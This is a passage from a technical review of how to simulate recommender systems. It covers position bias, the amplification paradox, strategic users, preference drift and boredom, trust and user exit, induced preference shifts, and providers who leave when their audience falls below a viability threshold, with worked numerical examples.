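In a successor to that simulation, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) uses a softmax for $P_{\text{own}}$ and the recommender's scores for $P_{\text{rec}}$. This makes it easy to vary the recommender's influence. But users follow a bad recommender as often as a good one, and their tastes don't directly affect what they choose when they do, so the model is poorly suited to comparing policies by user welfare.

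The share of consumption that comes through recommendations is a poor estimate of $\eta$ because it includes items that people would have found anyway. Zielnicki and colleagues compared the chance that users watch a title recommended to them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference arose because the titles were recommended to people already more inclined to watch them. Another 42% came from targeting people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect, and only 7% came from the effect it would have on anyone. A causal estimate of $\eta$ requires an experiment that withholds or randomises recommendations.

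### Separating taste from position

Estimates of taste also have to allow for position bias, the tendency of users to click on items near the top of a list because of where they are. A common model, set out in *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025), multiplies two probabilities:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{relevant} \mid \text{item, user}) \times P(\text{examined} \mid \text{position}).$$

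Suppose item A is always shown first and gets clicks from 30% of users, while item B is always shown second and gets clicks from 10%. Perhaps everyone looks at both items and A is more popular, in which case B would still get 10% if the two were swapped. Or perhaps the items are equally good and only a third of users look at second place, in which case B would get 30%. We can't tell from the click log which explanation is right, because the items never changed places. If it is the second, a modeller who attributes the whole difference to taste will underrate any policy that puts B first.

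Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, prove that this problem also affects a popular family of models that add a position score and a relevance score. If each item appears at only one position, infinitely many combinations of scores fit the clicks equally well. To fix this, it is enough to show one item in both first and second place, another in second and third, and so on, until items link all the positions. Similar items at different positions can also serve as links, provided relevance changes smoothly with the items' features. Even then, a model that describes users imperfectly can give biased estimates if its errors are related to where the old policy placed items.

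The most direct remedy is to randomise. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) describes a method that randomly swaps the first result with a lower one and compares the clicks. Platforms do this sparingly because it shows some people worse lists. In *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments*, Friedberg, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) instead reused old A/B tests from LinkedIn's "People You May Know" page, which suggests people to invite. The tests changed how the ranking predicted and weighed factors such as whether the suggested person would accept. This moved suggestions up and down for reasons that were supposed to be unrelated to the viewer's own interest.

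An ordinary regression implied that moving up one place raised the chance of an invitation by 0.5 percentage points, while the estimates based on the tests ranged from 3.8 to 6.3 points. When Friedberg and colleagues analysed whole sessions, the ordinary regression gave the wrong sign, perhaps because people who are keen to send invitations scroll further down the page. The test-based estimates have weaknesses too. People who are likely to accept may also be people the viewer knows well, and an effect of six points per place cannot continue far down a list. Still, a simulator fitted to the raw log could be wrong about the effect of position by a factor of ten.

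Raw data on how often users choose items at each position need careful interpretation. In *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026), a field experiment on a platform for one-off jobs, users were about 10 percentage points less likely to save a listing in 16th place than one in first. The experiment randomised which listings appeared but not their order, so the paper presents this figure as descriptive rather than causal.

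### The amplification paradox

An unrealistic choice rule can be useful if the aim is to study the recommender itself. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2021) sent test users with no preferences to a large production recommender. The users started from a random item, on average at the 50th percentile of popularity. After 50 steps, those who picked at random from the recommendations had reached the 83rd percentile, and those who always took the top recommendation had reached the 80th. Since these users had no tastes, their preferences could not explain the rise. When the test users instead had a strong dislike of popular items, their picks settled at a middling popularity.

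Treating such test users as stand-ins for people causes problems. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, tried to explain a conflict in research on YouTube. Bots that blindly follow recommendations encounter increasingly extreme videos, but people seem to reach such videos mostly by other routes, judging from logs of real browsing.

Their model has 600 users spread along a political spectrum and 600 items on five topics: 75 far left, 125 left, 200 centre, 125 right and 75 far right. Users get the most utility from topics close to their own position. Extreme topics appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. A given user gets the same utility from every item on a topic.

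The recommender uses collaborative filtering, which suggests items that similar people have consumed. It finds the 10 users whose histories are most like the current user's and scores items by how many of these neighbours consumed them, giving closer neighbours more weight. It then shows 20 items that the user has not yet consumed. To build up its data, all users first interact with it an average of 60 times each, picking each item with probability proportional to its utility.

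Horta Ribeiro and colleagues then take one user at a time, erase the user's history, replace it with a single item, and track what happens next under two choice rules:

- Random selection: the user picks any of the 20 recommended items with equal probability, like a bot in an audit.
- Utility-informed selection: the user picks a recommended item with probability proportional to its utility.

To decide whether the recommender amplifies a topic $q$ for user $i$, they compare the user's consumption with

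$$r_{iq} = \frac{\sum_{j \in q} m_{ij}}{\sum_{j} m_{ij}},$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the utility of item $j$ for the user. This is the share of the topic that the user would consume by choosing from the whole catalogue in proportion to utility, with no recommender. Consumption above this share counts as amplification, and consumption below it as de-amplification.

Under random selection, users see more and more far-left and far-right items wherever they start. For those who start with a far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rises from about 13% at the first step to about 17% at the 20th. Under utility-informed selection, by contrast, users who start in the centre rarely see or choose extreme items. No group consumes a larger share of extreme topics than it would choose without a recommender, and on average the share is smaller.

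Besides the choice rule, the two simulations differ in how the starting item is chosen. With random selection, it can come from any topic, while with utility-informed selection it comes from the user's favourite. This probably matters little, because the results are broken down by starting topic, and the tastes of a user who picks at random have no effect once the history is gone. The effect is also modest. Far-right items make up 12.5% of the catalogue, and even the random users drift only about five percentage points above that share.

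The no-recommender baseline is also unrealistic, because nobody browses a whole catalogue in proportion to utility. "De-amplified" here means that people see less of a topic than they would under an ideal search, which may still be more than they would find on a real platform without recommendations. De-amplification is not obviously good for users by the model's own measure of utility, since people who love a niche topic get less of it than they would choose. The result depends on how niche a topic is, not on its politics, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that harmless content such as Japanese carpentry might behave the same way.

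They call their study analogous to an "existence proof", because it shows that a simple model with one reasonable set of parameters can reproduce both findings. They did not test other parameters, and tastes in the model never change, so the study cannot establish that YouTube's recommender de-amplifies extreme content. It does undermine conclusions about people drawn from bots, since the same recommender, trained on the same data, led to opposite conclusions depending on how users chose.

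### Users who train their recommender

All the choice models above assume that people pick an item for its own sake. But people who know that a recommender is learning from them may also consider what it will show them next. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, distinguish naive users, who respond to each recommendation in whatever way they enjoy most, from strategic users, who choose a way of behaving $\pi$ that maximises their total utility over time:

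$$\pi^{\text{strat}} = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t, B_t)\right].$$

Here $Z_t$ is the item recommended at time $t$ and $B_t$ is the user's response, which affects later recommendations. A strategic user may skip a cat video they would enjoy so that their feed doesn't fill with cat videos.

To test whether people do this, Cen and colleagues built a music player, recruited 750 participants and analysed data from 657 of them. Everyone heard songs drawn at random from the same pool, so the groups differed only in their instructions. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others believed the study was about the general population's taste. After a warm-up session, some learned that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest learned nothing new.

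Participants who thought likes mattered most rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered most. Those who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not, skipped more songs within the first five seconds, and listened to each song for less time. They seem to have given up some enjoyment in the session to teach the algorithm their tastes.

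Participants may simply have been doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people who were told only about listening time also gave fewer likes and dislikes, although nobody had mentioned those to them. This is a reasonable answer, but another result fits their account less well. If people were adapting to the algorithm to get better recommendations, the information should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations, and the study found no sign of this. Cen and colleagues suggest that participants carried over habits from real platforms, which is plausible but makes the response look less like careful planning.

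Surveys suggest that strategic behaviour is common outside the laboratory. Cen and colleagues used ChatGPT to classify their participants' answers, and about 47% described behaving strategically on platforms they use, though the classification varied considerably between runs. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Of 100 users surveyed for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), most had deliberately acted to shape their own feeds, and 32 had tried to influence other people's. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) lists further tactics from earlier research, including withholding likes and ignoring content that users enjoy.

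Boutilier and colleagues, by contrast, expect most users to behave non-strategically and pick the option they like best, with some noise. The disagreement is partly about words, because they would not call a user strategic for planning ahead while taking the recommender's policy as fixed. Both kinds of planning cause the same problem for a simulator. Suppose a user with our three items at $\tau = 1$ expects that picking the best one will flood their feed, at a future cost of 1.5. The softmax probabilities change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.31, 0.51 and 0.19. A modeller who assumes that users don't plan ahead would conclude that this user likes the middle item best. If a new policy then reacts less strongly to each pick, the user will choose the best item more often, and a simulator fitted to the old data will fail to predict the change.

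A modeller can subtract such a penalty from each item's utility for some simulated users and check whether the ranking of policies changes. Cen and colleagues did not fit their model to the behaviour they observed, so for now the size of the penalty and the share of users it applies to would both be guesses.

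## Modelling how users change and when they leave

A choice model covers a single decision. To cover years, a simulation also needs rules for how each decision changes the user and whether the user comes back. The simplest rule is that the user's tastes $u_t$ stay fixed, so $u_{t+1} = u_t$. A recommender can then affect a user's long-run welfare only through what it learns and which providers survive.

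A simulation that covers only a few weeks may be able to treat users' tastes as fixed, but psychologists have found several ways in which consumption changes preferences. People tend to like something more after repeated contact with it, and they move towards choices that turned out better than they expected. Both effects push tastes towards whatever the recommender shows. People also get used to good things, so their satisfaction drifts back to where it started.

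### Growing interest and boredom

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, give a simple rule for tastes that grow with consumption. A user's interest in an item is a number $\mu$, and the user clicks on the item with probability $\phi(\mu) = 1/(1+e^{-\mu})$. Each time the recommender shows the item, interest changes by

$$\mu_{t+1} - \mu_t = \begin{cases} +\delta & \text{if the user clicks,} \\ -\delta & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

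Each time an item is shown, the user's interest in it changes by $\delta(2\phi(\mu) - 1)$ on average. If $\delta$ is 0.01 and interest is 1, the user clicks 73% of the time and interest grows by about 0.0046. If interest is −1, it falls by the same amount. Users therefore end up loving or hating an item, and when interest starts near zero, the outcome is largely luck.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, interest eventually passes any limit if the recommender keeps showing the item, so the policy controls only how fast this happens. They also simulate one user under five policies, each showing five items at a time for 5,000 steps. Every policy except random selection quickly narrows the user's strongest interests to five items. The policy that always shows the items with the largest $\delta$ produces the most long-run clicks and changes the user's tastes fastest. As a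 remedy, they suggest continually adding new items and limiting how often a user sees each one.

They also state that interest in every simulated item diverges, but this is wrong for about half of the items. They drew $\delta$ from between −0.01 and 0.01, and when $\delta$ is negative, a click lowers interest and a skip raises it, so interest keeps moving back towards zero.

Jiang and colleagues did not fit the rule to data, and other rules are just as plausible. In *RECSIM*, the paper behind Google's simulator, Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019) suggest a rule that keeps interest $I$ between −1 and 1 and moves it by $y|I|(1-|I|)$, where $y$ sets the speed, so interest hardly changes once it is near either extreme. In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, Brown and Agarwal (2024) make tastes depend on past selections but give older selections less weight, so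 a new policy can undo the effects of an old one. All these rules might fit a month of clicks about equally well, although they have different implications for whether a policy's influence is permanent.

Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues write in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* that psychological research shows people enjoy many goods less after repeated exposure, but recommendation algorithms seldom take this into account. A simple way to model the effect is to give each topic a satiation level $c$, which becomes $\rho(c+1)$ after the user consumes the topic and $\rho c$ otherwise. The user's enjoyment of the topic is then $b - \lambda c$, where $b$ is their enjoyment when $c = 0$.

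If $\rho = 0.5$, $\lambda = 1$, and a user's favourite topic is worth 3 and a second topic 2.5, a policy that always shows the favourite ends up providing 2 per period, because $c$ settles at 1. A policy that alternates between the two topics provides 2.42 on average. A modeller who assumed growing interest instead of boredom would have concluded that the policy should always show the favourite.

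Boredom can also set in within a session. In a variant of the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, each item is worth a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the one before. If the first item is worth 3, $\gamma$ is 0.7 and the user's time elsewhere is worth 1 per item, a user without impulses stops after four items, because the fifth would be worth only 0.72. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* uses a simulator that combines growing interest with boredom. In its boredom rule, three settings control how far back users remember, how much repetition they tolerate, and how large the penalty is beyond that point.

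In a log, boredom is easy to confuse with a change of taste. *CALMRec* (2026) therefore distinguishes between a user's passing intent, which lasts minutes to days; preferences, which last weeks to months; and saturation caused by the policy itself. If clicks on cookery videos fall because the user has lost interest, the policy should drop the topic, but if they fall because it has shown too many, a break would be enough. A platform can tell which by withholding the topic from some users and checking whether their interest recovers.

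### Hidden satisfaction

Users can also tire of a platform as a whole. Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, model this with two kinds of item. Tempting items, which they call chocolate, get more engagement now but reduce satisfaction with the platform. Wholesome items, or kale, do the reverse. The user's state is a running score $x$ of past exposure:

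$$x_{t+1} = \beta x_t \pm 1, \qquad \text{satisfaction} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s x_t}}, \qquad \text{engagement} = m \times \text{satisfaction}.$$

The sign is plus after a wholesome item and minus after a tempting one. The memory factor $\beta$ determines how slowly past exposure fades, $s$ is the user's sensitivity to that exposure, and $m$ is larger for tempting items.

Let $\beta$ be 0.7, let $m$ be 5 for tempting items and 4 for wholesome ones, and leave out the noise. A new user has $x = 0$ and a satisfaction of 0.5, so a tempting item wins the first step by 2.5 to 2.0. If the policy never varies, $x$ settles at $-1/(1-0.7) = -3.33$ with tempting items and at $+3.33$ with wholesome ones. Engagement per step is then as follows:

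| Sensitivity $s$ | Always tempting | Always wholesome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.46 | 2.03 |
| 0.067 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 2.92 |

The break-even point is $s^* = (1-\beta)\ln(m_{\text{tempting}}/m_{\text{wholesome}})$, or about 0.067 here. When $s$ is above it, wholesome items eventually produce more total engagement than tempting ones, overtaking them at the third step if $s$ is 0.3 and at the tenth if $s$ is 0.1. Raising the memory parameter $\beta$ to 0.9 lowers the break-even point to 0.022.

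These comparisons are about engagement. If we judge the policies by satisfaction, wholesome items win at every positive $s$, although only by 0.508 to 0.492 at $s = 0.01$. Sensitivity therefore determines whether a platform that pursues engagement will also satisfy its users.

A mix of the two policies in the table may work better than either alone. In one experiment, Mladenov and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.9, an $s$ of 0.25, and an $m$ of 8 for tempting items and 2 for wholesome ones. With these values and no noise, engagement per step settles at 0.61 for tempting items alone and 1.85 for wholesome items alone, but repeating two wholesome items followed by a tempting one yields 2.86. This agrees with their finding that it is better to recommend wholesome items when satisfaction is low and tempting ones when it is high.

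Mladenov and colleagues cite two live experiments as evidence that satisfaction changes slowly. In one, changes in the number and quality of ads gradually altered users' tendency to click over several months. In the other, more varied recommendations on YouTube had a similarly slow and lasting effect on engagement. These experiments support the idea that some hidden variable changes slowly, but they don't provide a value for $s$.

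Estimating $s$ is difficult because each recommendation has a tiny effect. In RecSim's *Developing an Environment* (2019), a tutorial built on this model, the recommender measures satisfaction with a standard error of 0.1. At $s = 0.01$, the two policies in the table differ in satisfaction by only 0.017. When Mladenov and colleagues added noise, the estimated long-run values of the two kinds of item became practically indistinguishable over a wide range of satisfaction. Making the recommender repeat each choice several times improved the learned policies by a factor of up to almost two.

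The tutorial's code differs from the original model in applying the engagement formula to the logarithm of engagement. This does not change the break-even point but widens the gaps, so that at $s = 0.3$ wholesome items come out ahead by 18.6 to 3.8. The text and code also differ on which end of the "kaleness" scale is wholesome. In the code, items with high scores reduce satisfaction and get more engagement, but users are more likely to pick items with low scores. The simulated users therefore favour wholesome items, contrary to the comment in the code. These signs are worth checking before reusing the code.

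### Losing trust

A dissatisfied user may also stop acting on recommendations. Ghanem, Leitner and Jannach (2022), in *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems*, simulated a film shop that can recommend what its customers like or what earns it the most. They modelled 610 consumers on real film ratings and ran the shop for 1,000 steps with 9,742 films. Each film's profit was random and unrelated to anyone's taste.

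After each purchase, consumers compare the film's utility $u$ with an expectation $e$, which is the level that only the best quarter of the films they have yet to buy would exceed. They add $(u-e)^2$ to a running total of good experiences $G$ if the film met the expectation, and to a total of bad experiences $B$ if it did not. Trust is

$$\text{trust} = \frac{G}{G+B},$$

and in the basic version it is also the probability that the consumer buys something in the next step.

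Recommending only the most profitable films earned more at first, but trust collapsed, and by the end total profit was about 26% lower than with recommendations based only on taste. The two best strategies combined taste and profit, and both finished about 20% ahead of the taste-only strategy. One gave taste 90% of the weight, and the other weighted taste and profit equally. Trust was much lower with equal weights, so a shop that looked only at total profit would have missed that this strategy served its customers considerably worse.

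Ghanem and colleagues also let consumers share their experiences on social media, which they say reinforces these effects. The profit-only strategy went from 8% behind to 17% behind as reliance on social media increased. But it was 26% behind with no social media, which is hard to reconcile with a reinforcing effect.

Some of these results follow from the way trust accumulates. Old experiences always keep their full weight, so a consumer whose good and bad experiences each total 50 points has a trust of 0.5, and ten more films that each fall one point short reduce it only to about 0.45. If old experiences counted for less over time, trust would be easier both to lose and to rebuild. There is little evidence for choosing a better rule for trust. In 2021, Adomavicius and colleagues listed the long-term effects of bad recommendations on trust among the questions researchers had hardly studied.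 The simulation also sets consumers' true utilities to the shop's own predictions plus a little noise, which gives the taste-only strategy almost perfect knowledge of them.

### Leaving for something else

The film shop's customers can buy less but have no other shop to go to. In the sessions that Ie and colleagues describe, users have a time budget, each item uses up its length minus a bonus for satisfying content, and the session ends when the budget runs out. That determines when a user stops for the day. For a user to leave for good, the modeller also needs an outside option, meaning what the user would get elsewhere. A simple rule is

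$$P(\text{leave}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\bar U - o)/\kappa}},$$

where $\bar U$ is the user's recent average utility on the platform, $o$ is the utility of the outside option and $\kappa$ sets how random the decision is. Some simulators have no such rule, and some users played by language models never disengage at all.

The value of users' outside option, meaning what they would get elsewhere, can reverse a conclusion about welfare. Suppose one policy gives users a utility of 2 a week and 1% of them leave each week, while another gives 3 a week and 2% leave. These exit rates are hard to tell apart in a short test, but users stay for an average of 100 weeks under the first policy and 50 under the second. The platform therefore delivers a total utility of 200 per user under the first policy and 150 under the second. If the outside option is worth $o$ a week, users gain $100(2-o)$ over that option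 under the first policy and $50(3-o)$ under the second. The second policy is therefore better for users when $o$ is greater than 1, even though they stay half as long.

*Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (Buhayh, Canel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the constant $o$ with a second recommender. Consumers all start with a general recommender and can switch to one that specialises in a niche, such as romance films. They keep a running average of utility, with two thirds of the weight on the past, and switch if that average is below 0.2 and the other recommender offers more. The paper varies whether consumers can take their histories with them and whether the old recommender keeps a copy.

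Over 30 simulated days, adding the specialist helped consumers with niche tastes in 35 of 36 combinations of dataset, algorithm and data rule. They generally gained most when they could not take their histories with them. In the most extreme case, with video game data, their average utility rose from 0.104 to 0.303 without their histories, but only to 0.133 with them. Buhayh and colleagues suggest that curious visitors with mainstream tastes bring irrelevant histories, which make the specialist's recommendations worse. Other consumers usually lost a little utility, though in one case they lost 26%.

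The exit rule had little influence here. In the film and video-game data, average utility with only the general recommender was between 0.10 and 0.17, so the typical consumer started below the threshold of 0.2. Consumers could also switch without penalty, which made the alternative more attractive than it would often be in practice.

Users may also have trouble finding out which alternative is better. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, give each user a software agent that compares offers from several platforms, all of which can exaggerate how relevant their items are. The agent learns an item's true value $r$ only after the user has consumed it. It then adjusts its correction $\omega$ for that platform alone, according to the gap between the claimed relevance $A$ and the true value:

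$$\omega \leftarrow \omega + \eta\,(A - r - \omega).$$

Without these corrections, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims perfect relevance and the agent can only choose at random. Zheng and colleagues prove that the corrections leave users at least as well off as on their original platform after enough interactions, provided that accurate comparison would help them enough and that exaggeration doesn't vary too much. The number of interactions that guarantees this grows in proportion to the number of platforms.

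Users can lose utility during the learning period. In one example, a user's original platform is worth 0.5, one rival is worth 1 and the other rivals are worth 0, but all of them claim to be perfect. With 32 platforms, the user's average utility over the first 16 choices is at most 0.09, compared with 0.5 for staying on the original platform.

In a simulated market with made-up items, users were worse off after 64 rounds but had gained an average of 0.048, on a scale from 0 to 1, after 4,096. About a third still ended up worse off. In a market built from Amazon products, there was no clear gain. The best item on offer improved by 0.039 on average, but randomness in choosing among the platforms lowered the value users received by 0.046. Zheng and colleagues measured value by the similarity between product descriptions and users' profiles, and they say their simulations don't establish actual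 consumer welfare. Even so, users who leave may spend a long time looking for the best rival, which is a reason not to set $o$ to that rival's utility.

### Whose preferences count?

Policies that change users' tastes are hard to compare because the ranking can depend on which tastes are used to judge them. A user might value an hour of documentaries at 3 and an hour of gossip at 1. A documentary feed leaves these tastes unchanged, but a gossip feed lowers the value of documentaries to 1 and raises that of gossip to 4. The documentary feed is better by the user's original tastes (3 against 1), but the gossip feed is better by the tastes it creates (4 against 1). A simulator that measures utility by the user's current tastes will score the gossip feed higher, at 4 against 3, because that feed has made the user easier to please.

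In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) warn that training a recommender for long-run engagement rewards this kind of manipulation. They propose that designers use past interactions to predict how a policy would change users' preferences, decide which changes are acceptable, and train the policy to avoid the rest. One standard they use is to compare the changes with how preferences would have developed without interference from the recommender. In their simulations, policies trained this way avoided manipulation and still produced engagement.

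Each possible baseline has problems. If we judge by the original tastes, we have to condemn a music service that teaches someone to love jazz, and an earlier recommender may have produced those tastes. Judging by the final tastes means approving of any manipulation that succeeds. Development without interference is hard to define, because friends, advertisers and rival apps would still influence people who stopped using a recommender. The modeller would have to decide which of these influences count as interference.

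Another option is to ask what users want on reflection. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends designing for users' deliberative, forward-looking preferences, which platforms could learn about by asking users directly. This would help a user who watches gossip and regrets it, but not if the feed had also changed what the user endorses on reflection. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight possible objectives for AI systems that influence their users' preferences, and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious.

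A modeller can score every policy by users' original tastes and by the tastes each policy produces, then report whether the ranking changes. If the gossip feed raised the value of gossip only to 2 and left documentaries at 3, the documentary feed would score higher by every one of these standards, and the modeller would not have to choose which standard to use.

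## Modelling providers who leave when their audience is too small

A recommender's options also depend on which providers remain on the platform. In *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, Mladenov and colleagues model departures with one rule. Time is divided into fixed-length epochs, and each provider $c$ has a viability threshold $\nu_c$, the smallest audience it needs in an epoch to stay. Any provider whose audience falls below its threshold leaves permanently at the end of the epoch.

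Since no new providers join, the set of providers can only shrink, and it eventually stops changing. The providers that remain form an equilibrium of the policy. Mladenov and colleagues judge a policy by its long-run average welfare, which is users' total utility per epoch averaged over an unlimited number of epochs. The epochs before equilibrium do not affect this average, however many there are, so only the surviving providers matter.

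### Six users and three providers

Suppose providers P1, P2 and P3 sit at 0, 2 and 4 on a line, and each needs two users per epoch. A user's utility is 2 minus the distance to the recommended provider, or zero if the provider is more than two units away. Let $\varepsilon$ be a small positive number.

| User | Position | Myopic policy | Utility | With redirection | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
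| A and B | 0 | P1 | 2 each | P1 | 2 each |
| C | $1-\varepsilon$ | P1 | $1+\varepsilon$ | P2 | $1-\varepsilon$ |
| D | 2 | P2 | 2 | P2 | 2 |
| E | $3-\varepsilon$ | P2 | $1+\varepsilon$ | P3 | $1-\varepsilon$ |
| F | 4 | P3 | 2 | P3 | 2 |
| Total | | | $10+2\varepsilon$ | | $10-2\varepsilon$ |

Under the myopic policy, P3 has only one user and leaves after the first epoch. F is then matched with P2, which is worth nothing to F, and the total is $8+2\varepsilon$ in every later epoch. Sending E to P3 would keep P3 from leaving but would leave P2 with only D, so the better policy also sends C to P2. Every provider then has two users, and the total is $10-2\varepsilon$ in every epoch. C and E each get $2\varepsilon$ less per epoch so that F can keep getting 2.

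It matters which users the policy redirects. Sending C straight to P3 would also keep all three providers, but C would get nothing and the total would be only $9+\varepsilon$.

The best policy does not always keep every provider. If each provider needs three users, the myopic policy loses both P2 and P3, and the total falls to $5+\varepsilon$. The best policy makes no attempt to keep P3 and sends F to P2 from the start, for a total of $8+2\varepsilon$.

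### Choosing which providers to keep

With thousands of users, the platform has to solve this as an optimisation problem. In a simplified version where each user makes one request per epoch, let $\pi_{uc}$ be the probability that the policy sends user $u$ to provider $c$, let $r(u,c)$ be the resulting utility, and let $y_c$ be 1 if the policy keeps the provider and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is

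$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ \sum_u\sum_c \pi_{uc}\, r(u,c)$$

subject to

$$\sum_c \pi_{uc} = 1, \qquad 0 \le \pi_{uc} \le y_c, \qquad \sum_u \pi_{uc} \ge \nu_c\, y_c, \qquad y_c \in \{0,1\}.$$

Under this solution, every user gets a recommendation, the policy recommends only the providers it is keeping, and each of those providers reaches the audience threshold it needs to stay. The platform can therefore repeat the solution every epoch. Mladenov and colleagues show that no policy that varies over time can beat this solution in the long run.

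Once the platform has decided which providers to keep, finding the best match for each user is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Deciding which providers to keep is much harder, since 50 providers allow about a quadrillion possible lists. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The thresholds make it hard. Suppose each provider appeals to exactly three users and will leave without all three. To satisfy every user, the platform has to find a set of trios that covers all the users without overlapping, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. Mladenov and colleagues attribute the hardness to the special case where all thresholds are zero, but that case is easy because the platform can keep every provider and give each user the nearest one.

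Good approximations exist because a new provider adds less welfare to a long list than to a short one. A greedy method that uses this property guarantees at least $1/e$, or about 37%, of the best possible welfare. Mladenov and colleagues instead let $y_c$ take fractional values, solve the resulting linear program and round the answer. In preliminary tests, this approach was faster than the greedy method and did at least as well.

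### What the constrained policy gains and costs

They then compared this constrained policy with the myopic one in simulations with 50 providers, about 4,500 users and a threshold of 80. Utility was minus the distance between user and provider, so zero was the maximum. In the skewed version, popular topics had many users, while niche topics had a few loyal ones. The averages over five runs were:

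| Tastes | Policy | Average welfare | Surviving providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Myopic | −2.41 | 43.8 |
| Uniform | Constrained | −1.23 | 48.0 |
| Skewed | Myopic | −5.68 | 34.4 |
| Skewed | Constrained | −3.40 | 42.0 |

More providers remained under the constrained policy in both cases, although its objective counts only users' utility. Choosing providers at random in proportion to their appeal did worse than the myopic policy, so spreading attention across providers is not enough.

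These thresholds are hard to meet, because 50 providers with a threshold of 80 need 4,000 of the roughly 4,500 recommendations. But tight supply explains only part of why providers leave. In another experiment, about 900 users with skewed tastes each received four recommendations per epoch, and the threshold was 9. Keeping all 50 providers would have taken only an eighth of the recommendations, yet the myopic policy kept about 12.

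This second experiment also varied how quickly users' returns diminish. Each further recommendation in an epoch was worth $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. Maximum regret, the most that any user loses compared with a policy tailored to that user, changed as follows:

| $\gamma$ | Policy | Average welfare | Maximum regret | Surviving providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopic | 48.6 | 36.6 | 11.8 |
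| 1 | Constrained | 63.6 | 37.9 | 34.2 |
| 0.51 | Myopic | 23.1 | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| 0.51 | Constrained | 30.4 | 14.2 | 44.8 |
| 0.1 | Myopic | 13.5 | 10.2 | 11.8 |
| 0.1 | Constrained | 18.0 | 7.2 | 47.2 |

All utilities shrink as $\gamma$ falls, so it is fairer to measure regret as a share of average welfare. As $\gamma$ falls, this share drops from 0.60 to 0.40 under the constrained policy but stays at 0.75 under the myopic policy. If a user's fourth recommendation adds little utility, the platform can use it to support a provider at risk of leaving, with almost no loss to the user. Without diminishing returns, the constrained policy has slightly higher maximum regret than the myopic one, and in the larger simulations some of the best-served users lost utility. To protect these users, a platform can subtract a multiple of maximum regret from the objective.

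Mladenov and colleagues also based users' tastes on real film ratings and Twitter follows. The constrained policy again kept more providers and gave users more utility on average, but they still invented the thresholds. With 1,000 users, one recommendation each and a threshold of 10, at most 100 of the 250 films could survive under any policy. In the Twitter simulation, at most 56 of the 300 accounts could survive.

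### Replacements, returns and bad weeks

The model assumes that the platform knows everyone's tastes and thresholds, that departures are permanent and that no new providers arrive. Mladenov and colleagues describe it as a starting point for more realistic models. The six-user example is small enough to show how much each assumption matters.

Errors about users' tastes do limited damage. Redirection is better in the long run as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, so C and E could each lose up to 1 per epoch, half of what F could lose.

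New arrivals matter more. Suppose that whenever P3's place is empty, a similar provider fills it by the next epoch with probability $a$. Under the myopic policy the newcomer also attracts only F and leaves, so after the first epoch the place is occupied a fraction $a$ of the time. The long-run average is then $8+2\varepsilon+2a$, and redirection is better only if

$$a < 1 - 2\varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the myopic policy wins only if replacements arrive more than 80% of the time. If one always arrives, the myopic policy earns $10+2\varepsilon$ indefinitely by driving out a provider every epoch, and a measure that counts only users' utility shows no harm. The same calculation applies if P3 sometimes comes back.

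A newcomer may also make something slightly different. If it arrives at 3 instead of 4, it attracts both E and F and survives, but P2 keeps only D and quits. The total settles at 9, which is better than with no newcomer but worse than with redirection for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5.

The modeller cannot safely use the same $a$ for both policies, because the policy affects who joins. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) argues that creators have less reason to invest in quality before they launch when early exposure is sparse or badly timed. A platform where providers rarely last more than one epoch after joining would probably attract fewer newcomers, and of lower quality.

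Random variation in audience size can also push a provider below a fixed threshold. If each of the six users has a 90% chance of visiting in a given epoch, all three providers reach two users each in only 53% of epochs ($0.9^6$), and the redirecting policy is almost certain to lose a provider within ten epochs. Mladenov and colleagues assume that large platforms have enough traffic for this variation to average out. When it doesn't, they suggest adding a safety margin above each threshold.

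*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) replaces the cut-off with a probability of staying,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-100(x-0.10)}},$$

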